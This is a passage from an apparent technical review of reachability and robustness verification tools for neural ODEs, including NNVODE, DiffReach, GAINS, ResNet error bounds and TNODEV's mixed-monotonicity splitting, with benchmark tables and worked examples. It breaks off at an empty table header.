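The next experiment used a neural network to control a car that must keep a safe distance from the one in front. NNVODE analysed the controller with three models of the cars' motion and proved it safe with each. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original physical equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear neural ODE. The nonlinear model took over a thousand times as long as the linear one, even though it has only two layers, of ten and four neurons.

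The largest models were classifiers for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For each model and perturbation size, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried to certify 50 random images. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and the perturbations changed either every pixel or only 80. The table shows the smallest and largest change to all pixels and the largest change to 80 pixels. The last column gives the average time per image for changes of ±2.

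| Model | States in the ODE block | Certified, all pixels ±0.5 | Certified, all pixels ±2 | Certified, 80 pixels ±25.5 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0.12 |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 100% | 96% | 96% | 0.50 |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 98% | 86% | 78% | 17.6 |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 294 |
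| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,736 |

These certified fractions are high, and all six models classify at least 96% of unperturbed digits correctly. But a change of ±2 is less than 1% of the pixel range, and verification took 29 minutes per image for the largest model.

More importantly, every ODE block in these classifiers is linear. Its solution at time T is a fixed matrix times the input plus a constant, so each block is equivalent to a single linear layer. In the convolutional models, the equation also passes through a layer of ten neurons, so the block can shift the state only within a ten-dimensional subspace. The experiment therefore tests star sets on convolutional networks more than it tests reachability for neural ODEs.

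Nonlinear blocks were far smaller, with between two and five states in a last test on random models that had two nonlinear ODE blocks each. Most runs finished within five minutes, but one with five states took 20 minutes. Running time depended much more on the number of states than on the number of inputs, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe scaling nonlinear ODE analysis to higher dimensions as a main challenge.

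### NNV 2.0 and NNV3

In 2023, the Vanderbilt group built NNVODE into version 2.0 of NNV, alongside support for recurrent and image-segmentation networks. The new version bounded the fixed-point attractor over ten seconds in 3.0 seconds. It also certified five out of five images on the small and medium convolutional classifiers for pixel changes of ±0.5, in an average of 16 and 120 seconds. These were smaller repeats of the 2022 tests, with the same linear blocks in the classifiers. (Sayed and colleagues later used NNV 2.0 as a baseline for TNODEV.)

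*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) keeps support for neural ODEs and adds a sampling mode, based on conformal prediction, for networks too large for a proof.

### Linear Taylor models with shared slopes

A graphics processor works best on arrays of fixed size. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model grows rapidly with the dimension and the degree of the polynomial. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, avoid this with DiffReach, a tool released in May 2026 that usually keeps only the linear terms:

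x = c + Az + I.

Here z describes the starting state, scaled so that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, together with the time since the start of the step. I is a box that contains everything the linear part misses. The description always has about n² numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. (A second version adds a limited set of quadratic terms.)

At each step, DiffReach inserts a candidate solution into the differential equation and integrates to get a better candidate. After a few rounds, it adds a remainder box. It finds this box by guessing and checking, as interval solvers do for a full enclosure, and enlarges it until one more integration gives a remainder that fits inside.

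If f is a neural network, this procedure needs a linear Taylor model of f(x). DiffReach obtains it from CROWN, a method for ordinary networks that works backwards from the output and places the network between two linear functions of its input:

W₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂.

When the slopes W₁ and W₂ differ, the gap between the two bounds on f(x) varies with x and does not fit the form c + Az + I. Earlier tools that combined CROWN with Taylor models therefore passed only plain ranges between the two methods. DiffReach forces W₁ = W₂, which makes the bounds parallel, and the gap between them becomes the remainder box. Forcing equal slopes may widen the gap slightly, but the result still captures how f(x) depends on the starting state.

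A one-dimensional case shows what this saves. Take dx/dt = −tanh(x) with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and for simplicity advance it with Euler steps of 0.1, so that each new state is x − 0.1 tanh(x). Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on x, so with tanh(x) within ±0.462 the range grows to ±0.546. With a shared slope, tanh(x) = 0.924x ± 0.014 on this range. The two terms in x now combine, and

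x − 0.1 tanh(x) = 0.908x ± 0.0014,

which gives ±0.455.

| After ten steps | Range of x |
|---|---|
| True range | ±0.18 |
| Linear model with shared slopes | ±0.19 |
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.12 |

In several dimensions, all coordinates depend on the same z, so the set can rotate and shear without the method having to enclose it in a new box at every step. This removes most of the wrapping effect, but the method still has to add the remainder boxes as intervals. In the example, the remainder grows from 0.0014 to 0.010 over the ten steps even though the true range shrinks.

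The input to CROWN is a Taylor model with a remainder, c + Az + r. Shen and Chou treat r as an additional input to the network. CROWN then returns one slope for z, which they keep, and one for r, whose contribution they enclose in a box. They prove that the resulting linear model contains every output of the network.

### How far DiffReach scales

Shen and Chou tested large systems on a single GPU and compared the size of their enclosures with the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples rarely reach the extremes of the reachable set, so the ratios of enclosure size to sample spread somewhat overstate how loose the enclosures are. The robot arm has two ratios, one for the horizontal range of its tip and one for the vertical range.

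| System | States | Time covered | Width relative to samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six linked quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 1.37 (average over positions) | 0.20 s |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 s | 1.75 and 1.96 | 0.05 s |
| Ten-joint arm, input set split into 512 parts | 40 | 1 s | 1.53 and 1.44 | 0.39 s |

Analysing a single quadrotor with 12 states took 0.14 seconds, so six times as many states increased the running time by only 41%. DiffReach's bounds on this system were also much tighter than those of immrax, an interval tool for the same hardware, which returned infinite volumes in up to 95% of runs.

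These figures weaken the older claim that deterministic methods cannot handle high dimensions. The evidence is weaker for neural ODEs, because the quadrotors and the arm follow known physical equations. The paper's continuous-time neural vector field is much smaller, with five states and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It predicts how a T-shaped object moves when a robot pushes it. Shen and Chou plot its reachable sets but give no figures comparable to those in the table.

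That model was also trained with a penalty on the size of its reachable set, which is possible because DiffReach can differentiate its bounds. The reachable sets were then much closer to the sampled ones, though accuracy fell slightly. Changing the model to suit the verifier may be the more practical route to larger neural ODEs, but it does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

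Long horizons remain difficult. On a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed reachable set was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. In twelve dimensions, a factor of 18.6 is an excess of only about 28% in each direction, but the median excludes the 42% of runs whose volume became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three tilt angles into eight parts in total reduced that share to 24%.

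Shen and Chou did not compare DiffReach with GoTube, NNV or CORA, or run it on the neural cartpole benchmarks. The longest sound reachable tube that any of these tools has computed for the cartpoles is still the two-second one from 2022.

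## GAINS and the ResNet error bound: verifying the discretised model

The sound tools described so far enclose the exact flow of a neural ODE, but a deployed model approximates that flow with a numerical solver, which takes a finite number of steps. The classifier or controller uses the state after the last step. A proof about the exact flow covers that state only if the solver's error is smaller than the safety margin the proof leaves.

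The discretised model and its exact flow can differ a lot. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with solver steps of various lengths, then tested them with more accurate solvers. Models trained with short steps kept their accuracy, but those trained with long steps lost much of it, and their computed trajectories crossed, which exact solutions cannot do. The long-step models had adapted to the solver's errors, so verifying their exact flow would mean verifying a different and worse classifier. Each data set tested, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, had a critical step size below which the problem disappeared.

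*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that a suitable network and step size exist for any desired accuracy, but the proof doesn't determine which step sizes are small enough for an already trained network.

With a fixed-step solver, one can verify the computed output directly. Each step is a weighted sum of evaluations of f, so the whole run unrolls into an ordinary feedforward network, and existing verifiers apply. Adaptive solvers are harder. They compute each step with two methods of different accuracy and divide the difference between the results by a tolerance, which gives an error estimate δ. The next step size is then

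h · δ^(−1/p),

where p is the order of the solver. Since δ depends on the state, a perturbed input can change the sequence of steps and even their number.

Such changes are easy to cause. Zeqiri and colleagues attacked models on MNIST, aiming only to make the solver take different steps. With pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they succeeded on 98.9% of images for ordinarily trained models and 99.3% for models trained against attacks.

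### Step sizes from a discrete set

Zeqiri and colleagues' verifier, GAINS, covers every sequence of steps the solver could take. An earlier version of the work, *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022.

An ordinary adaptive solver can choose from a continuous range of step sizes, so a ball of inputs generally leads to infinitely many sequences. GAINS requires a modified solver that can only multiply or divide the step by a fixed whole number α, which is 2 in all the experiments:

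- If δ ≤ α^(−p), accept the step and make the next one α times as long.
- If δ is between α^(−p) and 1, accept the step and keep its length.
- If δ > 1, reject the step and try again with one α times shorter.

Multiplying the step size by α multiplies the error by roughly α^p, so the threshold α^(−p) allows a longer step only when its error should still be acceptable. The first step size is a constant, an average recorded during training, whereas an ordinary solver computes it from the input.

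The modified solver needs at most about α times as many steps as the original, and Zeqiri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. But the certificate applies only to a model that runs with this solver and these settings, so GAINS gives no guarantee if the same weights are deployed with a standard adaptive solver.

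### A graph of every possible run

Even with discrete step sizes, the number of possible step-size sequences can grow exponentially, for example from three after one step to nine after two. GAINS avoids this by merging runs that reach the same time with the same step size. Each node of its graph represents one pair of time and step size, and has a range that contains all states the solver could have there.

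The equation dx/dt = −x illustrates the construction in one dimension, with inputs from 0.7 to 0.9, T = 1, α = 2 and a first step of ½. The solver uses Heun's method, which multiplies x by 1 − h + h²/2, and estimates its error by comparison with Euler's method, which multiplies x by 1 − h. Dividing the difference, h²x/2, by a tolerance of 0.1 gives δ = 5h²x. Doubling h quadruples δ, so the threshold for a longer step is ¼.

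| Node (time, step) | Range of x | Range of δ | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ½) | 0.700 to 0.900 | 0.88 to 1.13 | Accept: (½, ½); reject: (0, ¼) |
| (0, ¼) | 0.700 to 0.900 | 0.22 to 0.28 | Keep step: (¼, ¼); double it: (¼, ½) |
| (¼, ½) | 0.547 to 0.703 | 0.68 to 0.88 | (¾, ¼), with the step cut to end at 1 |
| (¼, ¼) | 0.547 to 0.703 | 0.17 to 0.22 | Double step: (½, ½) |
| (½, ½) | 0.427 to 0.563 | 0.53 to 0.70 | End |
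| (¾, ¼) | 0.342 to 0.439 | 0.11 to 0.14 | End |

Two paths meet at (½, ½), and GAINS gives that node a range that contains the states from both. GAINS always processes the earliest node first and, among nodes at the same time, the one with the largest step size. Each solver step either moves forward in time or reduces the step size, so GAINS has followed every path into a node before it continues from that node.

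The final range is 0.267 to 0.352. The solver's actual outputs run from 0.273 to 0.343, and the exact flow's outputs run from 0.258 to 0.331. A proof that the exact flow stays below 0.335 would be correct, but the solver returns 0.343 for the input 0.9.

Some of GAINS's excess arises because it doesn't track which inputs took which branch. Only inputs above 0.8 fail the first step, and all of these have a δ above ¼ at the second node. No input takes the branch to (¼, ½), but GAINS has to follow it because the node's range still includes inputs below 0.8.

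Zeqiri and colleagues bound the size of the graph using the solver's minimum step, h_min. Each step size can occur at no more than T/h_min time points, and there are about log(T/h_min)/log α step sizes, so the number of nodes grows as T log T. With their settings of T = 1 and h_min = 0.02, the bound is about 280 nodes. A graph with v nodes has at most v(v − 1)/2 edges, so their bound on the number of solver steps grows as T² log² T.

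That figure overestimates the work needed for the construction itself, since each node has at most three successors and one bounded solver step covers all of them. It is about right if one also traces linear bounds from every node back to the input. The full claimed running time is O(d + T² log² T) for a state with d coordinates. The d term can't count every multiplication, because a single fully connected layer of width d requires d² of them.

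### One linear bound from several paths

Ranges alone lose the connection between the output and the input. GAINS therefore also computes linear bounds with DeepPoly, a method for ordinary networks that, like CROWN, works backwards from the output. In the example, the direct path gives an output y of 0.391x and the other two paths give 0.381x, so

0.381x ≤ y ≤ 0.391x.

Suppose a classifier compares y with another coordinate that always equals 0.3x. The linear bounds are enough to prove that y is larger, but the ranges are not, because they allow y to be as low as 0.267 and 0.3x to be as high as 0.27.

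Several paths through a branching graph may give different upper bounds for the same quantity, and carrying all of them backwards would restore the exponential growth. GAINS has to replace them with one linear bound that lies above them all. A linear program gives the tightest such bound, but it has constraints at each of the 2ᵈ corners of the d-dimensional input box.

GAINS instead rewrites the larger of two bounds as

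max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + max(0, u₂ − u₁).

The last term is a ReLU, for which DeepPoly has a linear upper bound. For instance, let u₁ = 0.5x and u₂ = −0.5x with x between −1 and 1. Then u₂ − u₁ = −x, and on this range max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding u₁ gives the constant bound 0.5, the lowest straight line above both u₁ and u₂ on this range. GAINS repeats the step when there are more than two bounds.

On random test problems with up to 75 dimensions, linear programming gave tighter bounds than the ReLU method but took about 100,000 times as long. Zeqiri and colleagues had to sample the corners even for these problems. In higher dimensions, the ReLU method was both faster and tighter. Certifying one image involves hundreds of these problems with up to 512 dimensions, so speed determines which method to use.

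### Certified images and the role of training

The image classifiers have two convolutional layers, an ODE block with 512 states and a linear output layer. NNVODE's nonlinear blocks had at most five states. The table gives results on 1,000 test images, averaged over three training runs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.15 is about 38 of the 255 brightness levels.

| Images | Training | No perturbation | PGD attack, ±0.15 | Certified, ±0.15 |
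|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MNIST | Against attacks of ±0.11 | 99.2% | 88.3% | 0% |
| MNIST | Provable, ±0.11 | 95.5% | 84.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | Provable, ±0.22 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Against attacks of ±0.11 | 80.9% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Provable, ±0.11 | 75.1% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Provable, ±0.16 | 71.5% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

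GAINS certified nothing for models without provable training, including the MNIST model that withstood the attack on 88.3% of images. That model may be robust, but GAINS's bounds are too loose to prove it. Certification depends on training that penalises the bounds themselves.

Provable training passes the whole input box through the solver and adds the resulting worst-case loss to the ordinary loss. A further term penalises wide output ranges. The perturbation grows gradually from zero during training. Building the full graph for every image would take too long, so Zeqiri and colleagues follow at most eight sampled paths through it. These paths stay close to the unperturbed run at first and vary more later.

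The variety of sampled paths seems to matter little. On Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy at ±0.15 was 54.1% when following only the unperturbed run's step sequence and 54.8% with the sampled paths. Most of the benefit apparently comes from making f easy to bound.

For the best MNIST model, the attack and the certificate narrow the true robust accuracy to between 83.7% and 86.8%. This model loses seven points of ordinary accuracy, and the loss on Fashion-MNIST is 17 points, although Zeqiri and colleagues call such losses moderate. Training must also use a large enough perturbation. At ±0.2, the MNIST model trained with ±0.11 had a certified accuracy of only 0.2%, compared with 79.7% for the one trained with ±0.22.

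The GAINS paper also reports a CIFAR-10 model as evidence that the method scales. The model classified 60.8% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 57.1%, but only for pixel changes of up to 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level and smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file. The result shows that the computation runs on colour photographs, but it provides little evidence about robustness.

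### Certified forecasts

The time-series experiment used PhysioNet, a set of 8,000 intensive-care patient records, each covering up to 48 hours and 35 irregularly measured quantities. The model predicts the last measurement from data that excludes the 6, 12 or 24 hours before it. A recurrent encoder processes the earlier data, and a neural ODE carries the resulting state forward. Most quantities are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Zeqiri and colleagues count a forecast as robust if no perturbation within the limit raises its error above 1.1 times the unperturbed error plus 0.01.

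| Hours withheld | Training | Mean absolute error | Certified, ±0.05 | Certified, ±0.1 | Certified, ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | Provable, ±0.1 | 0.511 | 93.0% | 60.4% | 24.2% |
| 6 | Provable, ±0.2 | 0.576 | 99.8% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| 24 | Ordinary | 0.512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Provable, ±0.1 | 0.515 | 96.2% | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| 24 | Provable, ±0.2 | 0.537 | 99.1% | 89.4% | 50.5% |

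With 24 hours withheld, provable training at ±0.1 raised the error by less than 1%. Provable training reduced accuracy the most on the six-hour task, which should be the easiest. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the longer input is the cause, since the encoder reads more measurements and each adds to the overestimate.

The certified percentages should be read alongside the error. A model that always predicted the same values would be 100% robust by this definition, because no perturbation could change its error. Provable training may work partly by making the forecast depend less on the data.

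### One Euler step as a stand-in for the flow

GAINS verifies the solver's output, not the exact flow. In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) bound the distance between the solver's output and the flow, so that a proof about one can be extended to the other. They consider the simplest solver, a single Euler step of length 1, which maps an input u to u + f(u). This is a residual network (ResNet) with one block.

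The error formula comes from a Taylor expansion of the exact trajectory. For a state with one coordinate,

x(1) = x(0) + x′(0) + ½ x″(t\*) for some time t\* between 0 and 1.

The first two terms are u and f(u), the ResNet's output. By the chain rule, x″ is f′(x)·x′ = f′(x) f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian. The error is therefore

ε(u) = ½ f′(x(t\*)) f(x(t\*)).

Nobody knows t\*, but it is enough to bound ½ f′(x) f(x) over all states that the flow visits between times 0 and 1.

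Sayed and colleagues use the same formula for vectors, where a single t\* need not exist. For example, under the rotation dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, starting from (1, 0), the error has length 0.486, while ½ f′f has length 0.5 at every moment. The method still works because the exact error is ∫₀¹ (1 − s) x″(s) ds. The weights 1 − s integrate to ½, so the error is a weighted average of values of ½ f′f and lies in any convex set that contains them all, such as the box in their experiment.

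To verify the neural ODE through the ResNet, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute a full enclosure of the neural ODE's states from time 0 to 1.
2. Bound ½ f′f over this enclosure, which gives an error set.
3. Enclose the outputs of the ResNet.
4. Add every element of the error set to every element of the ResNet's enclosure, and check whether the result lies in the safe set.

To verify the ResNet through the neural ODE, step 3 encloses the neural ODE's outputs and step 4 adds the error set with its signs reversed.

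Their test used the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor from the NNVODE benchmarks, with input ranges between 0.05 and 0.16 wide. The first two coordinates had to end in [0.2, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.85]. The error was at most 0.064 in every coordinate, and the proof succeeded in both directions. Some sampled outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the ResNet's enclosure, so the proof needed the error set.

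For comparison they used an earlier bound by Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*. For a ResNet with N layers, it limits the distance to the flow to

C (e^L − 1) / (2NL),

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f and C bounds x″. On the attractor L is 3.62, which gives 0.64, too large to prove safety in either direction. Sayed and colleagues report that their error set has a volume about 16 million times smaller. In five dimensions this means about 28 times narrower in each direction.

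A factor of ten in that width comes from (e^L − 1)/L, which accounts for errors in early layers that grow in later ones. This comparison uses a network with one layer, which has no early errors to grow, so the older bound was certain to do badly. The rest comes from using a separate range for each coordinate instead of one symmetric limit for all.

### When the error set is too large to help

Step 1 of the procedure already requires a reachability analysis of the neural ODE, although Sayed and colleagues describe the procedure as verifying one model without running verification tools on the other. The last part of that enclosure bounds x(1) directly, so going through the ResNet is worthwhile only if the enclosure is crude and quick to compute, such as a single box found by guessing and checking. The procedure then amounts to one step of a classical interval solver, which also adds a bounded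 remainder to an approximate step.

A single step is also long. If the flow runs for time T and the Euler step has length T, the error is ½T² f′f. For dx/dt = −x with inputs from 0.7 to 0.9, and an exact enclosure in step 1, the results are:

| T | Exact flow | ResNet's outputs plus error set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.633 to 0.814 | 0.633 to 0.815 |
| 1 | 0.258 to 0.331 | 0.129 to 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.095 to 0.122 | −0.711 to 1.100 |

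The same happens at T = 1 if f is scaled up, since f and f′ both grow. The method therefore suits blocks that change their input only a little. If the gap between the ResNet's enclosure and the edge of the safe set is smaller than the error set, the proof fails even when both models are safe.

More layers would shorten the steps, but a deep ResNet need not be close to any sensible ODE, because C also depends on how fast the weights change with depth. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by N. The ResNet adds 1 to its input in total, while the neural ODE that interpolates the weights adds ⅓, and adding layers does not reduce this gap.

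A higher-order solver reduces the error faster than extra Euler steps do. *Numerical and statistical analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta time integration* (2025) bounds the difference between the derivatives of one midpoint step and those of the flow by terms proportional to h³. The constants involve second derivatives of f, so a verifier would have to bound these derivatives too.

The current method also requires f to be differentiable and independent of time, though Sayed and colleagues expect the method to extend to ReLU. In *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayed (2026) plans to extend it to recurrent and convolutional networks.

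### Solver error in SLR and GoTube

SLR and GoTube integrate their samples with ordinary solvers, and Gruenbacher and colleagues add nothing to the reported radius μm̄ for the solver's error.

The missing term is a bound e on the distance between the computed and exact end states of any trajectory. With this bound, the exact end state of a sample x is at most d(x) + e from the computed centre. If λ is a valid stretching bound, an input in the cap around x can add at most λr = μm̄ − d(x). The total is at most μm̄ + e, so it is enough to add e to the radius of the ball around the computed centre. The 10% margin at μ = 1.1 doesn't automatically cover e, because the caps already use it to cover the gaps between samples.

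The hard part is proving a value for e. A solver's tolerance limits the estimated error of each step, but the flow may amplify that error afterwards. In GoTube's ten-second cartpole run, the enclosures grew to about 260 times the width of the input ball. If a run takes 1,000 steps, each with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ that grows 260-fold, the total error is 0.000026, or 0.1% of the reported radius of 0.026. This is negligible, but it is only an estimate, and a proof would need validated integration of every sample, which LRT-NG does only for the centre.

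Results from one model may not hold for others. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) reports that three solvers gave practically the same training results on a simple system, but cautions that stiff or unstable dynamics may behave differently.

A small e is not enough to verify the deployed model with its coarse solver, because the surface theorem may fail. In the one-dimensional GAINS example, the solver's output drops from 0.3125 to 0.3052 as the input rises past 0.8, where the first step stops being acceptable. For the input interval from 0.796 to 0.806, the output at the centre is 0.3056. The outputs at the two endpoints, which form the surface, differ from this by 0.0054 and 0.0019, but the output at the interior point 0.8 differs by 0.0069. A search of the surface with μ = 1.1 would give a radius of 0.0059, which is too small to include the output at 0.8.

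Fixed steps rule this out if they are short enough. With adaptive steps, a tighter tolerance makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. Scenario bounds remain valid for the deployed model as long as the user runs the samples through that model's solver.

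## Mixed monotonicity and TNODEV: fast interval bounds with refinement

When a sound bound is too loose to prove safety, splitting the input set and bounding each piece may help. This can take hundreds of bounds, so each has to be quick to compute. Mixed monotonicity gives an interval bound by numerically solving a differential equation once. Sayed and colleagues applied it to neural ODEs in 2025, and in June 2026 they built it into TNODEV, a verifier that automatically splits undecided input sets.

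### Two trajectories that enclose all others

In a monotone system, raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another. If one trajectory starts at or below another in every coordinate, it therefore stays at or below it, so the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of an input box enclose all the rest. The two-dimensional linear system from the opening section is monotone. If both coordinates start in [−0.1, 0.1], its corner trajectories give the smallest possible box at t = 5, with half-widths of 0.014 and 0.0007. The logarithmic-norm bound at that time was 14.8.

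Few neural networks are monotone. Mixed monotonicity extends the idea with a decomposition function g(x, x̂), which must meet three conditions:

- g(x, x) = f(x);
- gᵢ never falls when any coordinate of x other than xᵢ rises;
- gᵢ never rises when any coordinate of x̂ rises.

The lower limits l and upper limits u of the box then follow one system of twice the original dimension:

dl/dt = g(l, u), du/dt = g(u, l).

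No trajectory escapes the box. If a state x inside the box touches the lower limit of coordinate i, so that xᵢ = lᵢ, then the velocity of xᵢ is gᵢ(x, x). Replacing the first x by l and the second by u can only reduce this value, so xᵢ rises at least as fast as the limit does. Coogan gives the full proof in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* and shows that every system with a Lipschitz f has a decomposition function.

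The remaining problem is to find a g that is easy to evaluate. Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *TIRA*, build one from ranges for the entries of the Jacobian:

gᵢ(x, x̂) = fᵢ(ξ) + Σⱼ αⱼ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ).

Here ξᵢ = xᵢ and αᵢ = 0. For every other coordinate j, let [a, b] be the range of ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. If its midpoint is zero or positive, ξⱼ = xⱼ and αⱼ = max(0, −a). If its midpoint is negative, ξⱼ = x̂ⱼ and αⱼ = max(0, b). The α terms are needed only when the derivative can take both signs.

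### A spiral by hand

A neural ODE with two neurons shows the whole procedure:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(x₂), dx₂/dt = −tanh(x₁) − x₂.

Both coordinates start in [−0.1, 0.1].

1. Compute a rough tube that contains all states from time 0 to T, and bound the Jacobian over it. If the tube allows ±0.2 in each coordinate, ∂f₁/∂x₂ lies in [0.96, 1] and ∂f₂/∂x₁ in [−1, −0.96].
2. Build g. Neither derivative changes sign, so g₁ = −x₁ + tanh(x₂) and g₂ = −tanh(x̂₁) − x₂.
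3. Integrate the doubled system. By symmetry, all four limits have the same size u, which follows du/dt = −u + tanh(u).

At u = 0.1 this rate is only −0.0003, so at t = 1 the box is still ±0.0997. The true range is ±0.051, because the flow shrinks the set as it turns. By t = 5 the box is more than a hundred times as wide as the true range.

The upper limit of x₁ is computed with x₂ at its highest, and the upper limit of x₂ with x₁ at its lowest. No trajectory meets both conditions for long. Without the decay terms, the box would grow by a factor of about 535 per turn, the same limit that repeated boxing approached in the opening section. The method therefore produces the full wrapping effect even though it has no time steps.

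A derivative that changes sign causes a different loss. Take dx₁/dt = 0 and dx₂/dt = x₁², with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ = 0 at the start. The derivative 2x₁ lies in [−2, 2], so

g₂ = x₁² + 2(x₁ − x̂₁).

The lower limit of x₂ moves at 1 − 4 = −3 and the upper limit at 1 + 4 = 5. At t = 1 the method gives [−3, 5], but the true range is [0, 1]. Splitting the input box at x₁ = 0 removes the error, because the derivative does not change sign on either half.

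Coogan also describes the tightest possible g, which minimises or maximises fᵢ over the current box and needs no cut here. But in general, the number of cases to check when evaluating it may grow exponentially with the dimension.

### Single-step, incremental and boundary versions

Sayed and colleagues tested three versions of the method in 2025. The single-step version integrates the doubled system once from 0 to T. The incremental version stops at intermediate times and restarts from the current box with new Jacobian bounds. The boundary version relies on the boundary theorem and runs the method on each face of the input box.

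The table compares them on the nonlinear spiral at t = 1 and the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor at t = 2. Lower tightness scores are better, and 1 is apparently a perfect fit. However, the scores cannot be relative to the exact reachable set, because one sound enclosure scores 0.99. The range given for the attractor covers three two-dimensional views.

| Method | Spiral: tightness | Time (s) | Attractor: tightness | Time (s) |
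|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 24.59 | 0.66 | 1.79–2.30 | 0.83 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 | 1.79–2.30 | 25.41 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 12.05 | 2.84 | 1.79–2.30 | 7.06 |
| CORA, whole set | 1.61 | 19.64 | 1.11–1.33 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary | 1.15 | 70.83 | 0.99–1.18 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 | 2.43–8.74 | 11.98 |

On the spiral, the incremental version took 96 times as long as the single-step version and did not improve the result. The theory explains why, since restarting the doubled system from its own box continues the same run, and the result can improve only if a shorter tube changes g. In the hand example, no shorter tube would change g.

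Using faces helps on the spiral, as it did with zonotopes. In the hand example, it reduces the box at t = 1 from ±0.100 to ±0.088. It made no difference on the attractor.

The 2025 presentation overstates one speed-up and understates others. It lists CORA's time on the attractor as 131 times the single-step time, but that ratio is for CORA's boundary version. The ratio for the whole set is 16. On the spiral, the presentation gives ratios of 25 for CORA and 6 for NNV, while the table implies 30 and 26.

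Sayed and colleagues also tried a variant that bounds the deformation gradient at time T instead of the Jacobian. Its single-step form halved the spiral's figure to 12.14, but on the attractor the variant's figures ranged from 8 to 41. Meyer and colleagues offer two ways to bound that gradient: interval arithmetic, which tends to be very loose, and sampling, which gives no formal guarantee.

### TNODEV's loop

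TNODEV takes an input box and a safe set, which may be a box or the set of outputs with the correct label. It handles pure neural ODEs, general neural ODEs, and neural ODE models of machines controlled by a separate network.

1. Run trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the input box. If one ends outside the safe set, return FALSIFIED with that trajectory.
2. Put the input box in a queue.
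3. Take boxes from the queue and bound the reachable set of each, in parallel on several processor cores.
4. If a bound lies inside the safe set, mark its box as safe. Otherwise cut the box in half along one coordinate and return both halves to the queue.
5. Return SAFE when the queue is empty, or UNKNOWN when the limit on iterations or time runs out.

TNODEV searches for counterexamples only once, at the start.

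Sayed and colleagues call TNODEV the first sound verifier for neural ODEs that combines this search, a reachability bound and repeated splitting. This is probably true of the complete pipeline, though not of its parts. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) had already combined splitting with mixed-monotone bounds for network-controlled systems, and Shen and Chou split input sets on a GPU a month before TNODEV appeared. The TNODEV paper's survey of earlier tools also omits LRT-NG and GAINS, which both give sound bounds for neural ODEs.

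### Choosing where to cut

TNODEV offers three rules for choosing which coordinate to cut. The *naive* rule cuts the widest side. *Most-sensitive-input-radius* (MSIR) multiplies each side's half-width by the largest Jacobian entry in that coordinate's column and cuts the side with the largest product. *Interval-norm-gradient* (ING) shifts the box slightly along each coordinate in turn, recomputes the bound, and cuts the coordinate whose shift changes the total output width most.

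In the example with dx₂/dt = x₁², let x₂ start in [−1.5, 1.5]. The naive rule cuts x₂ because its side is wider, which doesn't reduce the error. MSIR scores x₁ at 1 × 2 = 2 and x₂ at 1.5 × 0 = 0, so it cuts x₁, which reduces the error. MSIR needs only one interval pass through the Jacobian, while ING needs n extra reachability bounds for every cut.

ING has another flaw that the TNODEV paper does not identify. If f is linear, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so shifting a box does not change the width of its bound. ING's estimates are then all zero apart from numerical noise, so its choice of coordinate is arbitrary. The same is nearly true when f is nonlinear and the box is very small.

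### Speed and tightness of a single bound

In the first part of the evaluation, Sayed and colleagues compared one bound from each tool. Width here is the n-th root of the enclosure's volume. The input box had sides of 0.4 for the spiral and 0.02 for the attractor.

| Tool | Spiral: width | Time (s) | Attractor: width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
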